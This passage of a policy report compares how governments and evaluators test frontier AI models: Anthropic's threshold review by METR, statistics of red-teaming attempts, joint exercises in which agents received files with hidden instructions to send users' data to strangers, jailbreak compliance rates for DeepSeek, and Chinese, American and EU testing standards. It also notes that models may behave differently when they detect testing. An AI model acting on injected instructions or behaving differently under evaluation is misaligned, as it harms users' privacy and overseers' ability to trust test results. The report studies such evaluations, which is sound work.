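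METR was as independent as any evaluator in this field is likely to be. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. Anthropic still had the right to redact METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose the redactions and how far its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore knew how much they were taking on trust, but a rival government would probably have wanted to see the evidence itself.

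Crossing the threshold has limited consequences. Anthropic plans to record critical development work, look for threats from staff and AI systems, and publish further risk reports. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but the company says it "cannot commit to following" them alone. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders thought the February rewrite broke earlier commitments, though the company had always kept the right to revise the policy. The limited consequences may have made it easier for Anthropic to declare that the threshold had been met. If meeting it had required the company to stop training models, it would have had a strong reason to treat 1.97 as falling short of two.

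### The case for numbers and the case for judgment

Supporters of numerical thresholds want companies to commit to a limit before they know the test result and before a product launch depends on it. A number also makes later changes easier to see. In May 2026 Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the old text was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new text requires a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification. A reader may suspect that the company raised the threshold but can't easily prove it, as they could if a numerical limit had gone from 10 points to 20.

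Numbers also suit governments that do not trust each other's officials because, as Theodore Porter argued, a fixed calculation leaves less room for favoritism. The Anthropic case weakens this argument somewhat, because the company and METR had a number but still had to decide which tests to include, which companies' models to count and which earlier period to compare with. Those choices moved the result from 1.4 to about 2.

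Supporters of structured judgment want assessors to answer written questions using several kinds of evidence, state their confidence, and submit their reasoning to outside review, much as in safety cases for automated cars. They point out that a test score can go out of date within months and that developers can train a model to improve it. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. An assessor can take such problems into account, as METR did when it rejected Anthropic's survey but accepted its conclusion on other grounds. If the threshold had been a fixed pass mark on that survey, weak evidence would have been enough for Anthropic to pass.

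The weakness of relying on judgment is that the people with the most evidence usually work for the developer. An outside reviewer helps, but only readers who trust the reviewer can rely on the verdict. American and Chinese officials would each have to trust the other country's reviewer or send their own, who would need to see the developer's trade secrets.

Numerical thresholds seem most useful for deciding when to examine a model more closely. The EU uses its compute limit this way, and the yellow lines in the Shanghai framework have a similar purpose. A false alarm then leads to an unnecessary investigation rather than a blocked product, so the measure can be crude, and the two governments have less reason to fight over the exact limit. They could, for example, agree to test any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, provided each could check how much the other's developers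 had used. They could not work that out from the finished model. Stopping a model would still require better evidence than the trigger provides, and an agreed rule for unclear results, such as a gain of somewhere between 1 and 31 points.

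## Red-teaming protocols and the international network of testing institutes

A model that can help make a weapon is less dangerous if it reliably refuses to. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Red-teaming tests whether these safeguards hold when someone tries to get past them. Governments that disagree about which capabilities are too dangerous might still agree on how to attack a model and count the results. Nine countries and the European Union have worked on common test methods since 2024, but their first joint guidance omits red-teaming.

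### What a protocol has to fix

A claim that attackers "found no way past the safeguards" means little unless the reader knows who the attackers were, what access they had, how long they tried, and what would have counted as success.

The attackers in a red-teaming exercise might be ordinary volunteers, specialists in biology or computer security, or a program that sends thousands of requests. Whoever picks them is deciding whom the safeguards have to stop, because a skilled criminal may succeed where volunteers fail, and an ordinary criminal may have no chance even if experts succeed after three months.

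The access testers get to the model can matter even more. They might use it as a customer would, or the developer might switch off the filters for them. Anyone who downloads a model with published weights can run it without the developer's filters, so a test on the developer's website would miss much of the danger. Many leading Chinese models have published weights, while most leading American ones stay on company servers. A rule about access could therefore favor one country's industry while looking like a technical detail.

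The drafters also have to define success, since a model might give half of a dangerous answer, or a complete answer that is wrong. A model that refuses everything would pass any test that counts only harmful answers, so testers may also want to penalize refusals of harmless requests.

### How many attempts are enough

Suppose each attempt has a probability p of getting past the safeguards, and no attempt affects the next. The probability that n attempts include at least one success is

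1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 0.5 percent chance of eliciting a failure, 100 attempts have a 39 percent chance of eliciting at least one (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰), and 1,000 attempts have a 99 percent chance.

| Success rate per attempt | Found within 100 attempts | Found within 1,000 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | nearly 100% | 59 |
| 0.5% | 39% | 99% | 598 |
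| 0.05% | 5% | 39% | 5,990 |

If a protocol fails a model after one successful attack, the model in the middle row has a 61 percent chance of passing a test of 100 attempts and less than a 1 percent chance of passing one of 1,000. Almost any model will fail given enough attempts, so a requirement of "no successful attack" sets a limit only if it also specifies the number of attempts.

A clean result has the same weakness. If the true rate is 1 percent, the chance that 300 attempts produce no harmful answers is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So testers who see none in 300 attempts can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about 1 percent. At that rate, a million such requests from the public would produce 10,000 harmful answers. People might accept that for insulting poems but hardly for instructions on making nerve gas. Setting the number of attempts is therefore a choice about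 acceptable risk as well as cost.

The formula also makes test results look more conclusive than they are. Real attackers learn from their mistakes, so their hundredth attempt may be more likely to work than their first. Testers may also learn little more from 300 variations on one idea than from a handful. The 1 percent figure holds only for attacks like those the testers tried.

Someone must then grade the answers, usually with the help of another AI model. Suppose a grader misses 30 percent of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. If 0.5 percent of 1,000 answers are harmful, it will catch three or four of the five harmful ones and raise about ten false alarms. People can easily check the flagged answers, but they would have to read the rest to find the missed ones.

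### Joint tests among friendly governments

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began with a meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are AI safety institutes and similar offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) describes its purpose as helping governments understand the risks of advanced AI and suggesting ways to "minimize harm." The members planned to conduct research and joint testing, develop guidance on matters such as how to interpret tests, and include other countries.

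China took part in the 2023 summit in Britain that led governments to set up such institutes, but no Chinese body joined the network, whose membership has not changed since. American officials have tested Chinese models on their own, including DeepSeek V4 (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). The network's experience therefore shows how well governments on good terms can agree on tests.

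The first joint exercise tested Llama 3.1, an American model, on existing benchmarks for arithmetic, reading and general knowledge. According to a summary by Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, the exercise showed that testing in several languages was feasible but that the institutes needed to align their methods. The second exercise, which the network described in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), covered harmful answers and cyberattacks in ten languages. Korea AISI says its lessons were that grading is subjective, translation is imperfect and automatic scoring has limits.

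Every member of the network except the United States took part in the third joint exercise in 2025, though the testers used some software from CAISI, the American institute. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. Singapore led tests of whether AI agents, which use tools such as email to carry out tasks, would commit fraud or leak private information, and Britain led tests of the agents' hacking skill.

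In the first part of the exercise, the institutes gave two AI agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with hidden instructions to send the user's data to a stranger. Two other models graded the agents, and people who read the languages graded them separately. According to the human graders, one agent passed 33 to 57 percent of its tasks, depending on the language, and the other passed 14 to 35 percent. In the previous exercise, which used ordinary conversation, the best pass rates reached about 99 percent.

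Language had no consistent effect on the results. The first agent did better in English than in most other languages, but the second did not. With 156 tasks and a pass rate of 40 percent, sampling error alone is about 8 percentage points in either direction, and the institutes ran each combination of model and language only once. Translation also introduced errors, because a tool could fail if a name was changed in the task but not in the tool. Seah and colleagues therefore put more weight on patterns of behavior than on exact rates.

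The low pass rates also include results from harmless tasks, which an agent could fail by refusing them or by using a tool wrongly. In English, agents failed in some way to carry out about 30 percent of these tasks. A government that saw only the pass rate could think an agent was dangerous when it had only refused harmless tasks or made mistakes on them.

The graders sometimes disagreed about values, for example over whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name, or whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Their governments were on friendly terms and could discuss such cases and agree on a label. American and Chinese officials would probably find it much harder to agree about the website, which would be just one of the protocol's 156 tasks.

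The better AI grader disagreed with the human graders on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. The gaps were generally widest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The AI graders were usually too lenient. Some passed an agent that had begun a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, while people failed it for having started. In Mandarin, however, both AI graders were stricter than the human ones. Two countries that used the same AI grader in different languages could therefore apply different standards without knowing it.

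### Which settings changed the results

For the hacking tests, the British, Australian and EU teams gave two other models 119 exercises from two existing collections, Cybench and the easier Intercode. They then varied one setting at a time.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Using Cybench instead of Intercode | Much lower success rates, the largest effect of all |
| More randomness in the model's choice of words | Lower success for one model, no clear effect on the other |
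| Different wording of the instructions | No significant effect |
| Removing one of the agent's tools | No significant effect |
| Doubling the text budget to 5 million tokens | Hardly any effect |
| Ten attempts instead of five | Little further reduction in uncertainty |

Repeated attempts still mattered for individual exercises. On 45 of the 79 Intercode exercises, one model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. The other model did so on 39. A tester who tried each exercise once could easily have concluded that a model lacked a skill it had.

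The settings that engineers usually argue about thus mattered less than the choice of exercises, which is the decision closest to politics because it determines what sort of attack counts. But both models were weak. One failed Cybench exercises mostly because it used up its whole budget on unproductive searches, so a larger budget could not help it. More capable models may make better use of a larger budget, and the network's later guidance refers evaluators to British work in which larger budgets raised success rates on hacking tasks.

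### Dropping the word "safety"

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, not on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned the American AI Safety Institute into CAISI, with a stronger emphasis on innovation and national security. The network followed in December, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) quotes a draft that attributed the change to a "re-focus" of priorities.

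The British government, which became the network's coordinator, announced the change in a press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). The release presented evaluation as a way to build public trust, so that people adopt AI and the economy gains jobs. It used the word "safety" only in the network's old name.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for outside evaluators who run existing tests and have a computer score the answers. Much of the advice is sound and specific. Evaluators should define what they are measuring before they start, adjust their setup on one group of questions, and report results from another. They should record whether the model's safeguards were on, run each question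 several times, report the uncertainty, and check AI graders against people. They should also look for signs that the model knows it is being tested, although a lack of such signs does not prove that it is unaware.

Members also warned evaluators that automatic scoring can favor whatever is easy to grade by machine, "unintentionally privileging proxy measures over the construct of genuine interest." They pointed out that how evaluators combine repeated attempts, for instance by averaging them or counting any success, changes what the evaluation measures. The guidance suggests worst-case figures for assessing risk but leaves the choice to the evaluator.

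Of the six decisions in the noise example, the guidance covers the procedure in detail and helps evaluators choose which quantity to measure. It leaves them to decide which harm to test for, sets no limit or decision rule, and doesn't commit any government to accept another's results. The network's members excluded from the guidance red-teaming, tests of agents, and trials of how much a model helps its users. They also excluded the interpretation of results, which they had named in 2024 as something to work on together.

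The narrower remit may have kept the governments together. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, though its officials attended the network's meeting in July 2025. After the renaming it became more involved. In February 2026 the members published a list of agreed practices and open questions, which the US agency NIST issued as *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The July guidance then built mainly on a NIST draft. An administration that disliked the word "safety" could contribute to a project about measurement without conceding anything, and the other members got American expertise.

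The other reading is that the members gave up the purpose of the tests. A company choosing a chatbot and a government worried about weapons can use the same statistics, but only the government needs to know when a result is bad enough to act on. Officials might have worked that out together through the network, but the guidance leaves each of them to decide alone. France's institute came close to raising this problem in a companion article. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes that article's advice to begin by asking what decision a test will inform and which results would change it.

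The two readings are compatible, because the members could agree partly by leaving out the question of what counts as a bad result. The second reading goes too far if it implies that they lost interest in harm. They still give the risk of cyberattacks as an example of why to test, and they have said that later guidance may cover the excluded kinds of test, starting with agents. But the first reading gives little reason to expect agreement between rivals. Even allies found it easier to agree once they had set interpretation aside, and the narrower remit has not led China to join.

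### The ISO standard on red-teaming

The United States and China both sit on SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee that writes AI standards. The committee has a red-teaming project, ISO/IEC 42119-7, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*. The planned text will cover terms and how to choose risks and objectives, plan and carry out an exercise, and report the findings. It will offer guidance for every type of AI system, and its published scope does not mention a pass mark or a number of attempts.

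The committee registered the project on April 15, 2025. In August 2026, *Artificial intelligence*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN, still described it as an approved work item, an early stage in which experts prepare a draft. A joint working group with ISO's software engineering committee is writing the draft. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) name Adam Leon Smith of Britain as the group's convenor until 2027. Singapore has proposed a companion standard on testing systems that generate text, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* is to build on the red-teaming text and include methods for interpreting results, which the network left out.

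China is well represented on the committee. SESEC, a European project that follows standards work in China, counted more than 100 registered Chinese experts across SC 42's working groups and joint working groups in its *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). Some of them probably comment on the red-teaming text, but it is not among the five unfinished projects that SESEC lists as Chinese-led.

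Britain and the United States objected to one of those five projects, a Chinese-led framework for describing machine-learning models, but SC 42 voted in October 2024 to put it to a ballot and the project went ahead. Both countries also objected at the same meeting to two projects with Indian editors, so their objections may not reflect rivalry with China.

Another of the five deals with the risks of generative AI. At a meeting of China's national AI standards committee in December 2025, experts from Alibaba Cloud, who also contribute to that ISO text, proposed a Chinese standard on the same subject. They planned to borrow the ISO framework but expected to change the technical content so much that the result would not count as an adoption of the ISO text. Many of the Chinese experts present wanted to publish the national version first. An ISO text on red-teaming might be treated similarly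 in China.

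## Political content in Chinese and American AI tests

China has a national standard for testing generative AI services such as chatbots, and political speech comes first on its list of risks. The United States has also scored political speech, in reports on Chinese models by CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Each government has thus written its own view of acceptable speech into a test that produces a percentage.

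### Thirty-one risks and a 90 percent pass mark

China's standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It mainly covers services that could shape public opinion, and it supports the government's registration of them. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation from a Georgetown University research center, lists the drafting organizations, which include DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and an institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so some of the companies that have to pass the test helped write it. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the drafters, unlike British officials, did not have to choose between the two terms.

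An appendix lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | by ethnicity, belief, gender or age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
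| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
| Poor answers in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | gross inaccuracy, unhelpfulness | 20 |

Each company builds its own bank of at least 2,000 questions and updates it every month. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130, so the company chooses the subjects of the other 870. People then judge the model's answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and software judges its answers to at least 1,000. In each check, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks, with no margin for sampling error.

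The company also needs two banks of at least 500 questions each, one that the model must refuse to answer and one that it must not refuse. Testers try at least 300 questions from each bank. The model has to refuse at least 95 percent of those from the first bank and no more than 5 percent of those from the second. Because the second bank must cover China's political system, its history and its heroic martyrs, among other subjects, a company can't pass by making its model avoid politics, and the model has to give acceptable answers about the political system.

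The standard doesn't define what counts as an answer that harms the national image. Each company writes its own questions and its own criteria for judging the answers, so two companies could both report 92 percent after running quite different tests. The political judgments are in those criteria, which someone who sees only the percentage can't examine.

A model can also fail completely on one risk and still have a high average. If 50 of the 2,000 questions in a test bank are about subversion, a model that answers all 50 unacceptably and the rest acceptably will score about 97.5 percent. Beijing would hardly tolerate such a model, so it must be relying on more than the pass mark. Averaging would be even less suitable for testing dangerous capabilities, because one good set of instructions for a weapon could do enormous harm.

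The standard regulates training as well as answers. A company may not train on a website or other data source if more than 5 percent of the content sampled from it is "illegal and unhealthy," a category that includes the political risks. A foreign developer would therefore have to show Chinese officials records of its training data, and could not comply just by adding a filter to a finished model. CSET doubts that anyone can enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

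The 31 risks in GB/T 45654 include neither loss of human control over an AI system nor help with weapons of mass destruction. A question about nerve gas might fall under endangering national security, but the standard does not require anyone to ask it. China's Framework 2.0 covers both dangers, while GB/T 45654 was written mainly to regulate what services tell the public. The list also omits hacking ability, so a company could meet every number in the standard without measuring it. Chinese companies do worry about this ability. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Beijing company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, delayed publishing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks because the model was so good at exploiting security flaws.

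### How CAISI scored Communist Party narratives

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes the results. In one test, CAISI used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The DeepSeek model might still have passed China's refusal test, which does not require testers to use a jailbreak.

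CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the report to promote American products, saying it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." A Chinese reader could reasonably wonder whether CAISI ran the tests to assess safety or to support the American side in a trade dispute.

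TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. The ratio between these rates sounds more alarming than the rates themselves. The choice of American models may also have affected the comparison. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* (2025) notes that CAISI left out Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI that others had caught producing misinformation and hateful language.

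CAISI later turned the narratives into a "CCP alignment score," named after the Chinese Communist Party. The test consists of "politically sensitive questions," as CAISI calls them in a quote in Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), and flags for party narratives that an answer might repeat. The score is the average share of talking points that the model's answers endorse. If a question had four talking points and the answer endorsed one, that answer would score 25 percent.

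In its December 2025 report, CAISI gave Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, an alignment score of about 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English. The model showed very little alignment in Spanish and Arabic. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from the earlier DeepSeek study because CAISI had since added questions and flags.

CAISI describes a high score as heavy censorship, but agreeing with a government and refusing to discuss it are different behaviors. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* reports that DeepSeek's chatbot avoided questions about the Tiananmen massacre and deleted its own answers. Under CAISI's published definition, a model that refused every sensitive question might look less censored than one that gave the official view alongside others, because a model repeats no talking points when it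 refuses to answer.

### The case for measuring censorship

The subject still matters despite these flaws. People increasingly get information from chatbots, and many companies build products on Chinese models because they are cheap and capable. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who did so struggled to remove the party's guidance of public opinion from the models. Europeans could encounter Chinese government narratives in a chatbot without knowing that it runs on a Chinese model.

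Political slant can also be hard for any one user to notice. StopFake, a Ukrainian fact-checking group, describes an audit that asked six models seven questions about the war in Ukraine. DeepSeek's answers in English and Ukrainian were mostly accurate, but several of its answers in Russian endorsed Kremlin talking points. Someone who asks only in English would not see this difference, so systematic tests are useful.

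A test of political accuracy needs an answer key, and governments disagree about the answers. *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025), published by the American company NewsGuard, counts "Taiwan is a part of China" among the false claims that Chinese models repeated. Under GB/T 45654, a model that denied the claim could count as promoting separatism. Retraining the model to do better on one test would make it do worse on the other. CAISI's flags cover only the Chinese government's narratives, so a model that faithfully repeated Washington's talking points could receive no flags.

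Testers could avoid part of this dispute by asking the same question in several languages and counting how often the substance of the answer changes. They would not have to decide first who is right about Taiwan. For measuring consistency, the gap between Kimi's 26 percent in Chinese and 7 percent in English is more informative than either figure alone. The test would apply equally to American models. But a model that was equally one-sided in every language would pass, and Beijing might not consider the difference between languages a fault.

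CAISI has since stopped publishing political scores. Its 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain none, although President Trump told it in his AI Action Plan to test Chinese models for party talking points and censorship. In an August letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called this a critical gap and asked whether CAISI would resume the tests. He also complained about CAISI's unstable leadership, noting that one head lasted four days and the next about three months.

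### Eight months behind or two

CAISI's report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, is easier to check than its first DeepSeek study. It covers hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not choose them based on the results. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about 8 months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about 2 months.

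To calculate the gap, CAISI borrowed a method from student exams. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. On CAISI's scale, the probability that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + 10^((δ − θ) / 400)),

so a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which DeepSeek's results had put on roughly the same level, scored 999. On a task that V4 solves half the time, Opus should succeed about 76 percent of the time. CAISI found that V4 performed much like OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about 8 months old.

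The two models were close on some benchmarks and far apart on others:

| Benchmark | Are the tasks public? | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | yes | 90% | 91% |
| FrontierScience | yes | 74% | 72% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | yes | 74% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | yes | 32% | 46% |
| PortBench (software) | no | 44% | 60% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | not fully | 46% | 63% |

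V4 did relatively badly on the two benchmarks whose tasks are not fully public. This would make sense if developers had trained their models on public questions or tuned them to those questions, as carmakers tuned their cars to the exhaust test. But V4 also fell well behind on the public hacking tasks, so secrecy explains only part of the difference. DeepSeek's report included none of the three benchmarks with the largest gaps.

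Committing to the benchmarks in advance doesn't make the choice neutral. CAISI gave each of its five domains equal weight. A Chinese tester could give more weight to science and mathematics, where V4 did well, and find a smaller gap without making an error. CAISI did report a result that favored DeepSeek: V4 cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In the 2025 study, the cost comparison had favored an American model.

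### Which results a rival could check

A Chinese laboratory could repeat much of CAISI's work on Chinese models, because their developers publish the weights. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) labels its current benchmarks as public or private and describes the setup. CAISI ran the downloaded model on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check for mistakes. It also used a prompt that Z.ai supplies for mathematics problems. Scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without that prompt, so a tester who left it out could have underrated the model.

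The American half of the comparison is harder to check because CAISI measured the abilities of the leading American models with some safeguards switched off, and the public can't get those versions. A Chinese tester using the ordinary service would meet more refusals, might underestimate the American models, and could in good faith report a smaller gap.

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, is the best candidate for a shared test. It gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Nobody has to judge whether an answer is politically acceptable, because the attack either works or doesn't. American and British officials used the benchmark in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and Z.ai published its own score for GLM-5.3,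 according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Even this test leaves some room for argument. CAISI's own report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 percent, while the joint report with Britain, published the same month, gives it 24 percent. The difference is small, but the two scores would fall on opposite sides of a limit set at 23 percent. The broader finding still looks solid. CAISI and UK AISI, using partly different tests, both concluded that GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6 at hacking, though the British institute rated it lower on longer attacks.

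The results differ in what a rival would need in order to repeat them, and in what the two governments might dispute afterwards.

| Result | What a rival would need | What might remain in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score of a Chinese model | public tasks and published weights | the settings |
| DeepSeek V4's 8-month lag | private tasks, and American models without some of their safeguards | which benchmarks to include and how to weight them |
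| 94 percent compliance under a jailbreak | the requests and the jailbreak | which requests count as malicious |
| CCP alignment score | the questions and narrative flags | whether agreeing with the party is a fault |
| China's 90 percent pass mark | the company's questions and criteria | which answers are acceptable |

Giving a rival the materials for the last two tests would help it see the political assumptions in them, but wouldn't make it more likely to accept those assumptions. In the jailbreak test, both governments would probably consider a request for help with a cyberattack on a hospital malicious, but they would probably disagree about a request for help organizing a banned protest. They could start with the requests that both consider malicious.

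CAISI's latest published assessment of a Chinese model, from September 17, 2026, concerns the hacking ability of GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that CAISI ranked it as the most capable open-weight model in that field. The narrower subject makes the finding easier for Beijing to take seriously, but CAISI's official goals do not. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the center the job of assessing "malign foreign influence" from adversaries' systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) also listed supporting the adoption of American AI abroad as an aim. An agency with these goals can still measure honestly. A Chinese laboratory can check its results by rerunning a public test, but would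 have to take the agency's word for the results of a private one such as PortBench.

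## Fundamental rights in European AI standards

The Chinese standard and CAISI's early reports turned political judgments into percentages. The European Union is attempting something similar with fundamental rights, such as the right not to be discriminated against. Its AI Act requires companies to protect these rights but leaves most technical detail to standards committees. Because the EU's members have already agreed on a charter of rights, the case shows what can be lost when a value is turned into a number, even among governments that largely share that value.

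### How a standard gains legal force

The AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if, for example, it helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a welfare payment, or if it keeps a product such as a medical device safe. Developers of these systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias, allow human oversight and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the law gives no figures for any of these requirements.

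The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies whose members are national standards organizations, to supply the detail. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission says that it reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard then gain a "presumption of conformity," which means that the authorities treat them as meeting the legal requirements it covers. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then find its own way to prove that it has met a vaguely worded law. Developers of facial recognition and other biometric systems may assess their own products only if they follow the standards in full, while developers of most other high-risk systems may do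 so anyway.

The EU has separated laws from technical detail this way since 1985, mostly for goods such as toys and elevators. An elevator committee has to decide how strong a cable must be, whereas JTC 21 has to decide how much more often a hiring tool may be wrong about one group of people than about another.

The Commission's review criteria make these standards harder to write, because drafters must avoid interpreting the law but also leave no room for arbitrary choices. The AI Act mentions bias without defining it, so a committee must either interpret the law by defining bias exactly or leave companies to choose a definition.

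### Two missed deadlines

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The committee missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reports that CEN and CENELEC then gave the late drafts to small groups of experts and dropped the final vote for any draft that did well in its public enquiry. This saves time, but it removes the members' last chance to reject a text that has changed since the enquiry.

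Lawmakers also postponed the legal requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the start date for uses such as hiring and credit from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. For AI inside regulated products, the date is now August 2, 2028. Lawmakers gave the late standards as one reason in the regulation, so a private committee's lateness helped delay a law that elected politicians had passed.

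By early December 2026, only one of the standards carried the presumption of conformity. The table combines the list in a Luxembourg government data sheet, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), with later announcements, including DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | quality management | in force since October 14 |
| prEN 18228 | risk management | German public comment closed on November 11 |
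| prEN 18283 | bias | draft opened for public comment in October |
| prEN 18229, three parts | logging, transparency, human oversight | in development |
| prEN 18282 | cybersecurity | in development |
| prEN 18284 | quality of datasets | in development |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the finished standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life. The standard therefore covers how a company organizes its work and leaves limits on a product's bias to later standards. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, to which the EU's compute threshold applies.

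Although it could have saved time, the Commission refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on the same subject, because the standard and the AI Act mean fundamentally different things by "risk." ISO's management standards deal largely with risks to an organization's own objectives, while the Act is about harm to other people. ISO/IEC 42001 came from SC 42, the committee on which both the United States and China sit. If rivals used its vocabulary for a joint AI test, they could still disagree about whose losses "risk" covers.

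### Three measures of a hiring tool

The bias standard has to deal with a mathematical problem as well as a legal one. Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to recommend applicants for interviews. From each of two groups, A and B, 1,000 people apply. In group A 500 are qualified, and in group B 200 are, perhaps because people in group B went to worse schools. The employer can check the tool in three ways:

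- Precision is the share of recommended people who are qualified.
- The miss rate is the share of qualified people whom the tool fails to recommend.
- The false alarm rate is the share of unqualified people whom it recommends.

Even if the tool has a precision of 80 percent and a miss rate of 20 percent in both groups, which sounds fair, its false alarm rates can differ. Group A has 500 qualified and 500 unqualified applicants. The tool finds 400 of the qualified applicants. These make up 80 percent of its recommendations, so it recommends 500 people, 100 of them unqualified, and its false alarm rate is 100/500, or 20 percent. Group B has 200 qualified and 800 unqualified applicants. The tool finds 160 of the qualified applicants and recommends 200 people, 40 of them unqualified, so its false alarm rate is 40/800, or 5 percent.

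The same steps work for any numbers. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified, v the precision and m the miss rate. The tool correctly recommends a share p(1 − m) of the group. For each correct recommendation it makes (1 − v)/v wrong ones, and these fall on the unqualified share, 1 − p. Therefore

false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m).

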